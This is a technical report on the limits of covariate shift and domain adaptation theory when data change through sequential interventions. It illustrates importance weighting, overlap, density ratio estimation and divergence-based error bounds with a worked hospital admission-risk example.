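# Limits of covariate shift and domain adaptation theory under sequential interventions

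## Source and target distributions, interventions, and the claim to be tested

Domain adaptation is the machine learning study of models trained on one population and used on another. Its theory gives conditions under which a model's error on the new population exceeds its error on the old one by at most a stated amount. In the best-studied case, covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the way outcomes depend on inputs stays the same.

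The usual illustrations of domain adaptation involve a single change. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) describes a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner, whose images differ from those of other scanners, and a survey taker who stands on a city's main square and so meets too many people who live in the centre. In other settings, the data change repeatedly. For example, doctors act on a risk score, the hospital refits the score to the results, and the doctors act on the new score, in a cycle that continues for years. Each action changes the data from which the next model learns, and people choose each action based on what happened before. It is hard to determine how far the theory's guarantees hold in such a setting, partly because several different things go wrong at once.

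### A hospital risk model

A hospital wants to predict which of its patients will need emergency admission within a year. For each patient it records inputs X (age, blood pressure, current medicines) and, a year later, the outcome Y, which is 1 if the patient needed admission and 0 if not. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of inputs and outcome. The marginal distribution P(X) gives how common each combination of inputs is, regardless of outcome. The conditional distribution P(Y|X) gives the probability of admission for a patient with given inputs. The joint distribution is the product of the other two, P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X).

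Suppose that X records only whether a patient is over 75, and that the hospital has 1,000 patients. Of the 250 who are over 75, 100 need admission, and of the other 750, 75 need admission. The marginal probability of being over 75 is 0.25, the conditional probability of admission for someone over 75 is 0.4, and the joint probability of being over 75 and needing admission is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

A predictor h turns inputs into a prediction h(X). The hospital picks h from a hypothesis class, the set of predictors it is willing to consider, such as all scores that add up points for age, blood pressure and medicines. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake; the simplest, the 0–1 loss, is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The expected error of h is its average loss over the whole distribution:

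ε(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)]

Kouw and Loog call this quantity the risk, but this report uses that word for what may happen to patients. The hospital cannot compute it exactly because it has only a finite number of records, but ordinary learning theory bounds how far the average loss on those records can be from it. This bound applies to new patients from the same distribution. As Kouw and Loog point out, it does not limit how far the average loss can be from the expected error under some other distribution, so it does not cover a second hospital that buys the model.

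The source distribution is the one that produced the training data, and the target distribution is the one on which the model is judged. Here, ε_S(h) is the expected error of model h at the first hospital, and ε_T(h) is its expected error at the second. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) reports that most results in the field bound ε_T(h) by ε_S(h) plus a measure of how much the two distributions differ. These results assume one-shot transfer, in which the model is trained on one fixed source and tested once on one target fixed in advance.

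A model's error can differ between two hospitals even if only their age mix differs. Suppose the model predicts "no admission" for everybody. At the first hospital it is wrong for 175 patients in 1,000, or 17.5%. At the second, half the patients are over 75, but the admission rates within each age group are the same as at the first, 40% for patients over 75 and 10% for the rest. The error there is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 25%. No predictor that uses only the age group could do better at either hospital, since most patients in both groups are not admitted. The error is higher at the second hospital because more of its patients are over 75, and their outcomes are harder to predict.

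### Kinds of shift

The two hospitals illustrate covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs among patients with a given outcome, stays fixed. In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes.

Much of the literature concentrates on covariate shift. *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (2022) explains that this case is attractive because the best possible predictor stays the same if P(Y|X) does. For label shift, suppose admissions at the first hospital double during a hard winter, from 17.5% to 35%, while the age mix stays the same among admitted patients and among the rest. The probability of admission for a patient over 75 then rises from 40% to about 63%, so the best prediction for that group changes from no admission to admission. Label shift therefore generally breaks the covariate shift assumption, even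 though P(X|Y) stays constant. Concept shift would occur if the hospital opened a same-day clinic for breathlessness and patients with the same records as before then needed emergency admission less often.

Authors do not use these names consistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected definitions of covariate shift from the literature and found one under which P(Y|X) changes, although the term usually means that P(Y|X) stays fixed. Their own definition of concept shift, for problems where the inputs cause the outcome, requires P(X) to stay fixed. They mentioned the case where both distributions change, but considered it impossible to solve at the time. Here, concept shift means any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes, which is more convenient for studying interventions because they may well change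 both. Chen and Xia likewise treat the two changes as components of one shift, and their bound on the target error has a term for each.

Most of the theory also assumes overlap, which means that any input that can occur under the target can also occur under the source. If the second hospital treats children and the first never has, the first hospital's records contain no data on P(Y|X) for children, so they can't support the assumption that it is the same at both hospitals. When covariate shift and overlap both hold, weighting each old record by the density ratio corrects for the new mix of patients. This ratio is the probability density of the record's inputs under the target divided by their density under the source.

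### Interventions, aim and adaptive choice

Nothing so far depends on why the distributions differ. An intervention is an action that sets a variable or replaces a mechanism in the process that generates the data. *FOCUS* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses the standard notation do(X = u) for an intervention that replaces the equation that normally determines X with the fixed value u. This is called a hard intervention, and under it X's usual causes no longer affect X, while every other equation stays the same. A soft intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) contrasts knocking a gene out, which is hard, with silencing it, which is soft. At the hospital, taking every patient off a drug D is a hard intervention on the variable "takes D", and a guideline that makes doctors slower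 to prescribe D is a soft one. Both differ from selecting the patients who happen not to take D, since many of those patients never had the illness that D treats.

A choice of action is targeted if it aims at a particular variable, mechanism or region of inputs. A sequence of choices is adaptive if each may depend on earlier data, models and results. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2019) distinguishes adaptive experiments, in which the researcher uses the results of previous interventions to design each new one, from non-adaptive experiments, in which the researcher designs all the interventions before collecting any data. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has been observed so far.

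Intervening, aiming and adapting often occur together, which makes it easy to blame one for the effects of another. They can also occur alone:

- A hospital moves to a new building on a date set years earlier. Staffing, equipment and waiting times all change, so this is an intervention, but it aims at none of them in particular, and no earlier result influenced the date.
- An auditor pulls the file of every patient over 90, as the audit plan laid down from the start. She targets a region of inputs. She does nothing to the patients, and nothing she finds alters the plan.
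- Another auditor draws files at random, fifty at a time, and stops once his estimate of the model's error is precise enough. His choice after each batch is adaptive, though he leaves the patients' care alone and favours no group.

A sequence of interventions can be fixed in advance. A trial protocol might withdraw drug D from one ward in January and from another in February, whatever happens in January. This report concerns the hard case, an adaptive sequence of targeted interventions. For example, the hospital withdraws D from the patients with the highest scores, refits the score, and uses the new score to decide what to withdraw next and from whom.

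### The claim

The claim to be tested is that the guarantees of covariate shift and domain adaptation theory do not extend to sequences of interventions. The argument for it has three premises.

1. The theory needs P(Y|X) to be the same under source and target, and interventions can change P(Y|X).
2. The theory needs a target fixed independently of the training data, and adaptive choice removes that independence.
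3. The theory covers a single transfer, whereas errors in a sequence can accumulate.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that fits the premise about P(Y|X). A score correctly shows that drug D raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors see the score and take patients off D, and admissions fall. The hospital then fits a new score, using the inputs recorded before the doctors acted and the outcomes recorded after. Because the patients who stopped taking D are still recorded as taking it, the new score understates the drug's risk. The old score's success has changed the relation between recorded inputs and outcomes.

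Training and test data can be dependent even when P(Y|X) stays the same. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, consider an engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to propose a new protein with better properties. Training the model does not affect how well a given protein works, so it does not change P(Y|X). Ordinary covariate shift assumes that the training and test data are independent, but here the engineer's choice of what to test next depends on the training data, including its chance variation.

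Errors can also accumulate. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) explains that when a model's predictions influence its later inputs, one mistake can lead to situations unlike any in the training data, where further mistakes are more likely. How much this matters depends on the horizon, the number of steps in the sequence.

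No premise concerns targeting specifically, and its effect is more a matter of degree. An intervention aimed at a small group of patients can concentrate the target distribution where the source has few or no records, which weakens overlap and increases any measure of the distance between the two distributions.

The argument is loose, partly because two of its premises are only about what can happen. Interventions can change P(Y|X), but this shows only that the guarantee is unsafe without further information about the intervention. The premises also cover not one theory but several results that rely on different assumptions. A theorem that assumes a stable P(Y|X) no longer applies when an intervention changes it, but a bound with a separate term for that change, such as Chen and Xia's, may still hold with a larger value. Each premise therefore needs to be tested separately against the results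 that rely on the condition in question.

### True theorems that do not help

"The theory does not extend" could mean at least four things, and they call for different remedies.

The most obvious limit is that a theorem does not apply when one of its premises is false. The theorem is still true, and the model may still perform well. For example, a hospital whose P(Y|X) has changed may find that its old score works as well as ever, though no theorem guaranteed this.

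Even when its premises hold, a transfer bound can contain a quantity that nobody can know in advance. One classic bound includes the joint error λ, the smallest sum of source error and target error that a single predictor in the hypothesis class can reach. Estimating λ requires outcomes from the target, which the second hospital will not have until it has observed its patients for a year. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, observe that no statistical test can confirm the covariate shift assumption without target outcomes either. The problem is worse in an adaptive sequence, because the target of the fifth step does not exist until somebody has seen the results of the fourth.

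A bound can also be true and computable but too large to be useful. An error rate never exceeds 1, so a bound of 1.3 is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. Breitholtz and Johansson say a practical guarantee should be both computable and close to the error in deployment. Useful bounds are harder to get for long sequences. If the chance of an error at each step is at most 5%, adding these bounds over thirty steps gives a bound of 150% on the chance of at least one error.

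Finally, even a small bound may concern the wrong quantity, because domain adaptation theory bounds prediction error, while a hospital that intervenes wants its patients to do better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a medical centre that uses a survival model to allocate a therapy. Under the new policy, patients who would benefit go without the therapy, while patients who gain nothing from it still receive it. The model had already predicted worse survival for the patients who are harmed, so the survival gap between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours widens. The model separates the two groups well both before and after the change, so a guarantee about its predictions could have held throughout.

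## The assumption that outcomes depend on inputs in the same way everywhere

The argument against the theory begins with P(Y|X), so it matters exactly what the theory assumes about this distribution and where the assumption enters the mathematics. In symbols, the covariate shift assumption is that

P_S(Y | X = x) = P_T(Y | X = x)

for every input x that can occur under the target.

Some results need only a weaker assumption. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) assumes only that the average outcome at each input is the same under source and target. For a yes-or-no outcome such as emergency admission, this is equivalent to assuming that the whole distribution of outcomes at each input is the same, because the average is the probability of admission. For an outcome such as length of stay, it is a weaker assumption, since the spread could change while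 the average stayed the same.

### The weighting identity

A hospital with outcomes only from the source can still work out a model's target error. The derivation, which follows Kouw and Loog, uses the covariate shift assumption once and overlap once. It starts from the target error:

ε_T(h) = Σ ℓ(h(x), y) P_T(y|x) P_T(x)

where the sum runs over all inputs x and outcomes y (for continuous inputs, an integral replaces it). The covariate shift assumption lets P_S(y|x) take the place of P_T(y|x):

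ε_T(h) = Σ ℓ(h(x), y) P_S(y|x) P_T(x)

Overlap guarantees that P_S(x) is above zero wherever P_T(x) is, so it is safe to multiply and divide by P_S(x). Writing w(x) for the density ratio P_T(x)/P_S(x) gives

ε_T(h) = Σ w(x) ℓ(h(x), y) P_S(y|x) P_S(x) = E_S[w(X) ℓ(h(X), Y)]

where E_S is the average over the source distribution. In words, the target error equals the source error with each example weighted by its density ratio. Training or testing a model with these weights goes by the name of importance weighting. If the covariate shift assumption fails, each example needs a further factor, P_T(y|x)/P_S(y|x), and nobody can estimate that factor without outcomes from the target.

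For example, let X be 1 for patients with heart failure and 0 for all others, and let Y again be emergency admission within a year. The source is a general hospital and the target is a heart clinic.

| Patients | Share in source | Share in target | Weight | Probability of admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 | 0.1 |
| X = 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 | 0.6 |

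The hospital's admission rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. Weighting its records gives 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 3.5 = 0.03 + 0.42 = 0.45. This is the clinic's true admission rate, 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6, calculated without any outcomes from the clinic. The admission rate is also the 0–1 error of a model that predicts "no admission" for everybody, so the example is an instance of the identity.

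### When weighting changes the choice of model

The identity concerns the error of a given model. Whether weights also help to choose a model depends on the hypothesis class. Shimodaira (2000) gave the classic result in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. He studied which weights on the observations give the best predictions in the target population when a model is fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable.

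If the class is misspecified, meaning no model in it matches the true P(Y|X), the best weights in large samples are the density ratios. If the class contains a matching model, weighting all observations equally is best. For moderate samples, Shimodaira found that the best weights lie in between, and proposed a criterion for choosing them from the data.

The heart failure example shows why misspecification matters. Suppose the hospital fits a single admission probability for all patients. No such model is right, but the best single value is 0.20 for the hospital's mix of patients and 0.45 for the clinic's, and only the weighted fit gives 0.45. If the hospital instead allows one probability for each value of X, it will estimate 0.1 and 0.6 whatever the mix, so weighting does not change the estimates.

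*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof of the general result. At any single input, the true parameters maximize the expected log-likelihood, so they also maximize its average over any distribution of inputs, including P_S(X) and P_T(X). The same model is therefore best for both the source and the target, and unweighted training already optimizes for it.

Weighting then tends to make the estimate less precise, because the fit relies on fewer observations. Suppose Y is proportional to X apart from random noise, and X takes the values 1 and 2 with the same probabilities as the two groups above (0.8 and 0.2 in the source, 0.3 and 0.7 in the target). Weighted and unweighted least squares both give the right slope on average, but the variance of the weighted estimate is about 65% higher.

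Shimodaira proved his optimality results only in the limit of infinite samples, and he compared only weighted versions of maximum likelihood. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to finite samples and other algorithms in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They proved that, for a broad range of correctly specified models with a fixed number of parameters, no algorithm beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor once the sample is large enough. For misspecified models, they showed that unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer even with unlimited data, in cases where the weighted version finds the right one.

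Ge and colleagues argue that modern models have so many parameters that they are close to correctly specified. This is plausible for some uses, but it is not a theorem, and an earlier result they discuss counts against it. In some very flexible classes of functions, unweighted training is provably worse than the best method under covariate shift. A hospital whose model adds up points for age, blood pressure and medicines should probably assume that the model is misspecified.

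*Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (Hou and Xia, 2026) points out that even with a correct model, an unbiased estimate of the target error generally still requires weights. The clinic may get the best available model without weighting and still be misled about how often the model will be wrong.

### Overlap and the cost of large weights

Where overlap fails, reweighting cannot correct the estimate. If 30% of the clinic's patients are children, and the hospital has never treated children, the weighted sum omits their share of the clinic's error. A sign of this gap is an average weight of 0.7 over the source, since under full overlap the average is always 1. Some methods for estimating weights force the average to be close to 1, which helps prevent extreme weights but would also hide the gap.

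A model may produce predictions for inputs that the source lacks, but those predictions come from the model's assumed form. Liang's *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* shows that training a linear model determines its coefficients only along the directions in which the source inputs vary. Any values along the other directions fit the source equally well. If every patient at the hospital had the same blood pressure, the records would contain no information about the blood pressure coefficient.

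Partial overlap is more common, and it increases the variance of the weighted estimate. In the heart failure example, one fifth of the hospital's patients carry 70% of the total weight. With 1,000 hospital records, the weighted estimate of the clinic's admission rate has a standard error of about 0.036. About 194 outcomes from the clinic itself, roughly a fifth as many, would give the same precision.

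The quantity that governs this loss is the average squared weight, E_S[w(X)²]. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that it equals 1 plus the variance of the weights, and that it is a measure of the distance between the two input distributions (the exponential of a quantity known as the second-order Rényi divergence). It is 1 when the distributions are the same and 2.56 in the example. They prove that, for a loss between 0 and 1 and a model chosen without looking at the m records, the target error exceeds the weighted average loss on those records by at most

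2M ln(1/δ) / (3m) + √(2 E_S[w²] ln(1/δ) / m)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where M is the largest weight. For 1,000 records and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.13 in the example, against 0.08 if the clinic's patients were just like the hospital's.

If the weights have no upper limit, this bound is useless. Cortes and colleagues prove another that requires only that the average squared weight be finite, but it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to m^(−3/8) rather than m^(−1/2). They also prove a lower bound that depends on the variance of the weights, so the loss of precision does not come only from a loose proof.

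Unbounded weights are not always a problem. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a source spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a target with density −log(x). The weight grows without limit as x approaches 0, but the average squared weight is 2, less than in the example with two groups.

The average squared weight can grow very fast when the source and target are normal distributions. If they have the same spread, it is 2.7 when their means are one standard deviation apart, 55 when they are two apart, and about 8,100 when they are three apart. If they have the same mean but the target is wider, it becomes infinite once the target's variance reaches twice the source's. Almost all the weight then tends to fall on a handful of extreme records, and the rest have little effect on the model.

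Cortes and colleagues ran a simulation in which a learner chose among linear classifiers using weighted data. When the standard deviation of the source was 0.75 times that of the target, the learner succeeded fairly quickly. When it was 0.3 times, the error stayed close to 50%, about the same as guessing, even with 5,000 training examples.

A correctly specified model avoids most of this increase in error. In the bound of Ge and colleagues for linear regression with one input, the error of unweighted maximum likelihood grows with 1 plus the squared distance between the means. When the means are three standard deviations apart, this factor is 10, compared with 8,100 for the average squared weight. The improvement comes entirely from knowing that the relation is a straight line, and the source contains few records where that knowledge matters most.

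A common remedy for large weights is to cap them. Hou and Xia found in simulations that capping made the error of a weighted regression vary much less from sample to sample. Capping also introduces bias. In the heart failure example, a cap of 2 would lower the estimated admission rate from 0.45 to 0.27. Cortes and colleagues warn that capping does not always improve performance.

### Estimating weights that nobody knows

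So far the density ratio has been treated as known. In practice the hospital must estimate it from unlabelled data, meaning the inputs of patients at both places without their outcomes. According to Liu and colleagues, most earlier theory assumed either that the ratio was bounded or that it was unbounded but known exactly. They drop both assumptions but make others.

The method first estimates the ratio of the target density to the density of a mixture of source and target. With an even mixture, this relative ratio cannot exceed 2. A density ratio of 3.5 becomes about 1.56, and one of 1,000 becomes 1.998. The method caps the estimate just below its maximum, raises the cap as the sample grows, and converts the result back into an ordinary density ratio. It then uses these estimated ratios as weights in a regression.

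Liu and colleagues prove that the estimated ratio approaches the true one if the relative ratio is smooth enough and some sufficiently high power of the weights, above 2, has a finite average. If all powers have finite averages, the regression can also learn at nearly the best possible rate, as though the ratio were known. This requires much more unlabelled data than labelled data. For the least smooth ratios the theory covers, the number of unlabelled records must grow as the square of the number of labelled ones, so 1,000 patients with outcomes would require roughly a million without (ignoring constants). That may be realistic for web text, but a heart clinic is unlikely to have so many patients. The analysis also assumes that the true regression function belongs to the class. They leave open the misspecified case, where Shimodaira's result gives the clearest reason to use weights.

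Lee and Ma study a doubly robust estimator, which depends less on accurate weights. It combines estimated weights with a pilot model, a preliminary estimate of the average outcome at each input. For example, one can estimate the clinic's admission rate by averaging the pilot model's predictions over the clinic's patients, then adding the weighted average of its errors on the hospital's records as a correction.

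Suppose the pilot gives 0.5 instead of the correct 0.6 for patients with heart failure, and their estimated weight is 3.0 instead of 3.5, while everything about the other patients is right.

- The pilot alone gives an admission rate of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.38.
- Weighting alone gives 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 3.0, or 0.39.
- The doubly robust estimate is 0.38 + 0.2 × 3.0 × (0.6 − 0.5), or 0.44.

The true value is 0.45. The remaining error of 0.01 is the product of the share of heart failure patients in the source (0.2), the error in the weight (0.5) and the error in the pilot (0.1). If either the weight or the pilot had been exactly right, the error would have been zero.

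Lee and Ma prove the first finite-sample bounds for training a model in this way. The main term in their bound on the excess target error is four times the product of the error in the weights and the error in the pilot. If both errors shrink as n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the smaller sample, their product shrinks as n^(−1/2). Plain weighting typically needs weights accurate to about n^(−1/2) to do as well. For correctly specified models with a fixed number of parameters, the excess error falls in proportion to 1/n, and the quality of the pilot and the weights does not affect that rate. Lee and Ma assume throughout that the class contains the true regression function and that the estimated weights are bounded.

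Hou and Xia construct confidence sets for the true regression function, weighting the distance between functions by how common each input is in the target. A hospital could use these sets to test whether an old risk curve is right for the clinic's patients. The sets' guarantees require a known density ratio.

These results make adaptation more practical when the covariate shift assumption holds, but that assumption alone does not ensure success. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists several impossibility results that apply even when the assumption holds and the learner has unlabelled target data. None of the new methods protects against a change in P(Y|X). The name "doubly robust" can mislead here because it refers to errors in two estimates, and the outcomes behind both the pilot and its correction come from the source.

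### A variable that nobody recorded

P(Y|X) can change even if every patient's body works as before and every doctor acts as before. Suppose heart failure has an early stage (U = 0) and an advanced stage (U = 1), and the hospital records the diagnosis but not the stage. At both the hospital and the clinic, the probability of emergency admission is 0.2 in the early stage and, to keep the arithmetic simple, 1 in the advanced stage.

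Half the hospital's heart failure patients have advanced disease, so their overall probability of admission is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, as in the original example. At the clinic, 90% of them have advanced disease, and the probability is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92. P(Y|X, U) has not changed, but P(Y=1|X=1) has moved from 0.6 to 0.92. The general formula shows why:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, U = u) P(U = u|X)

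where the sum runs over the values of U. A recorded input stands for a mixture of patients who differ in ways that nobody wrote down, and P(Y|X) changes if the mixture does, unless the changes happen to cancel or the unrecorded differences have no bearing on the outcome.

The clinic's true admission rate is now 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.92, or 0.674. Importance weighting still gives 0.45, and so does a doubly robust estimate with perfect weights and a perfect pilot. More records from the hospital would reduce the variance of both estimates but not their bias.

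No one can detect this problem from the clinic's unlabelled records. Two clinics could both have 70% heart failure patients, with advanced disease in half of these patients at one clinic, as at the hospital, and in 90% at the other. Without stages or outcomes, the two clinics' records follow the same distribution, so a method that uses only these records and the hospital's cannot distinguish the clinics, even though their admission rates are 0.45 and 0.674. Even someone who knew the admission probability for each stage could conclude only that a clinic's rate lies between 0.17, if all its heart failure patients have early disease, and 0.73, if all have advanced disease.

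A modest number of outcomes from the second clinic would probably show whether the assumption holds there, but those outcomes take a year to arrive. Among 50 heart failure patients at that clinic, the hospital's figures predict about 30 admissions, while the true expected number is 46.

Whether the mixture changes often depends on how patients reach the target. Suppose family doctors decide which patients to refer to the clinic. If they look only at the recorded diagnosis and otherwise choose at random, the heart failure patients they refer will have the same mix of stages as those they do not, and the covariate shift assumption holds. If they refer the patients who look sickest, the assumption fails, because the doctors are using information that is not in the record. Similarly, targeting an intervention by patients' recorded scores does not change P(Y|X) at the moment of selection, but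 targeting it by a doctor's judgement may.

Whether the covariate shift assumption holds therefore depends partly on which variables are recorded. It can be false for X alone but true for X and U together, even if the only difference is an extra column in the database. This complicates the premise that interventions take a problem outside the theory by changing P(Y|X). In this example, P(Y|X) changed although nobody intervened on the disease or its treatment, and whether a given intervention changes P(Y|X) will depend partly on what the hospital records.

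Weighting works again if the hospital and the clinic both start to record the stage of disease. Early-stage heart failure patients get a weight of 0.7 and advanced-stage patients a weight of 6.3, so the weighted admission rate is 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 × 6.3 = 0.674. Choosing which variables to add is a causal question, since some would not help and a few could make the estimate worse.

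Adding variables also tends to make weighted estimates less precise. The largest weight has risen from 3.5 to 6.3 and the average squared weight from 2.56 to 4.13. An extra variable never lowers the average squared weight and usually raises it, because a more detailed description of the patients captures more differences between the two populations. A longer record can therefore make the covariate shift assumption more credible while weakening overlap. This trade-off gets worse over a sequence of decisions because the weights for successive steps multiply.

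## Error bounds for one transfer between two fixed distributions

Importance weighting gives the exact target error, but only if P(Y|X) is the same in both places. Another group of results drops this assumption and settles for an upper limit on the error. The best-known result in this group comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009). For yes-or-no outcomes and the 0–1 loss, every predictor h in the hypothesis class satisfies

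ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

where d(S, T) is a divergence between the two input distributions and λ is the joint error.

### Deriving the bound

The derivation relies on comparing predictors with one another, which requires no outcomes. Let ε_S(h, h′) be the probability that h and h′ make different predictions for a patient from the source, and ε_T(h, h′) the same probability for the target. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two probabilities that any pair of predictors in the class can produce:

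d(S, T) = 2 max |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|

The factor of 2 is a convention, and the bound halves it away again. Let h* be the predictor with the smallest combined error, so that λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). The bound then takes three steps:

1. If h is wrong about a target patient, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).
2. By the definition of the divergence, ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d(S, T).
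3. If h and h* disagree about a source patient, one of them is wrong. So ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Putting the third line into the second and the second into the first gives the bound.

None of these steps assumes covariate shift. If P(Y|X) changes, λ may change, but the inequality still holds. This bound therefore does not require a stable P(Y|X), whereas importance weighting does.

In the heart failure example from the previous section, 20% of the hospital's patients and 70% of the clinic's have heart failure, and the probability of admission is 0.6 with it and 0.1 without. Let h predict admission for exactly the patients with heart failure. Its error is 0.16 at the hospital and 0.31 at the clinic. The largest difference between the two populations is the 0.5 gap in the share of patients with heart failure, so half the divergence is 0.5. No other predictor has a smaller combined error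 than h, so λ is 0.16 + 0.31 = 0.47. The bound on the clinic error is therefore 0.16 + 0.5 + 0.47 = 1.13, which is above the maximum possible error of 1. Importance weighting gives the clinic error exactly, 0.31.

If 92% of the clinic's heart failure patients need admission, as in the version with an unrecorded stage of disease, the weighted estimate of h's error is still 0.31, but h is wrong for only 8.6% of the clinic's patients. The bound falls to 0.91 because λ falls to 0.246. Unlike the weighted estimate, the bound is correct, though it is far above the actual error.

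### Why the divergence depends on the hypothesis class

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also give a simpler bound in their paper, using the total variation distance, which compares the probabilities of every possible set of inputs. They object to this distance because a finite sample isn't enough to estimate it accurately without assumptions about the distributions, and because it counts differences that don't matter to the predictors under consideration. The divergence counts only the sets of inputs on which two predictors in the class disagree.

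A small divergence may therefore mean that the two populations are alike, or that the class is too simple to distinguish them. Adding predictors to the class can only raise the divergence, because there are more pairs to compare, and lower λ, because there are more candidates for h*. So choosing a richer model won't necessarily improve a hospital's bound.

### Which terms the hospital can estimate

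The hospital can estimate ε_S(h) from its own records, which include outcomes. It can estimate the divergence from unlabelled records by training a second model to predict whether a patient came from the hospital or the clinic. The easier the two groups are to tell apart, the larger the divergence. In the heart failure example, the best rule is to predict "clinic" for everyone with heart failure and "hospital" for everyone else. This rule is wrong for 20% of hospital patients and 30% of clinic patients, so the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.3) = 1.

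This works only if the second model can separate the patients on whom any two predictors disagree from those on whom they agree, and if the hospital finds the best such model. For linear classifiers, finding it is computationally intractable, so people use an approximation. As Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledge, the approximation gives a lower limit on the divergence, but the error bound needs an upper limit.

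Random variation in the unlabelled records adds another term. With m′ records from each place, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if one replaces the true divergence with its estimate and adds

4 √((2v ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′)

Here v is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of points that its predictors can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with ten input variables, v is 11. At 95% confidence, the extra term is 0.60 with 10,000 unlabelled patients from each place and 0.07 with a million from each.

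The remaining term, λ, includes the target error of h*. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that a learner with enough target outcomes to estimate that error accurately would not need to adapt a source model. This difficulty is common. About two thirds of the groups of bounds in the summary table of Redko and colleagues' survey contain a term that nobody can estimate.

In practice, people assume that λ is small. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues did so in an experiment on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target. They reasoned that a single model giving positive weight to all positive words and negative weight to all negative words would probably work for every kind of product. They found that target error tended to be higher when a linear model could more easily tell the source from the target. They did not offer the bound as a numerical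 forecast, and for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above one half. *Euclid's Gift* (2025) uses the same bound to argue that training a vision-language model on geometry problems improves its spatial reasoning more widely. It omits λ because it takes the term to be effectively zero under an asymptotic condition. The assumption may well be right in both cases, but the unlabelled data are not evidence for it.

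Engineers often try to reduce the divergence by training a model on a representation in which source and target inputs look alike. But the representation may discard whatever distinguishes patients with different outcomes, which raises λ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that aligning the inputs cannot make the target error small if the best shared classifier performs poorly.

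### Other versions of the bound

The bound counts unavoidable errors more than once. In the heart failure example, h is the best available predictor at both places, yet its source error enters the bound twice, once on its own and once inside λ. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, derived an alternative that avoids this:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T) + ε_S(h, h_S) + disc(S, T) + ε_S(h_S, h_T)

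where h_S and h_T are the best predictors in the class for the source and the target. For the 0–1 loss, the discrepancy disc(S, T) is exactly half of the divergence. In the example h, h_S and h_T are all the same predictor, so the bound is 0.31 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.81. This is no longer vacuous, although it is still far above the true error of 0.31.

Neither bound is always tighter. Suppose the best predictor for the clinic predicts poorly at the hospital, but a slightly worse one does well at both. Then λ is small while the disagreement between h_S and h_T is large, so the bound with λ is tighter. Evaluating the bound from Mansour and colleagues still requires target outcomes, since nobody can identify h_T or its error without them.

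The main advance was to cover other losses. The discrepancy can use any loss function. It measures the average loss between the predictions of two hypotheses, h and h′, and takes the largest gap between the source and target averages over all such pairs. A hospital can use it to compare predictions of length of stay, for example. The bound itself requires a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, as absolute error does. Squared error does not, so Mansour and colleagues proved separate results for it about particular algorithms.

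Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, offer a more recent refinement. Their measure fixes one member of each pair to be the model h under study and compares it with every other predictor, so differences that matter only to other pairs drop out. In one version, the measure is a restricted form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the bound is

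ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + √(2 D_h(T, S)) + λ

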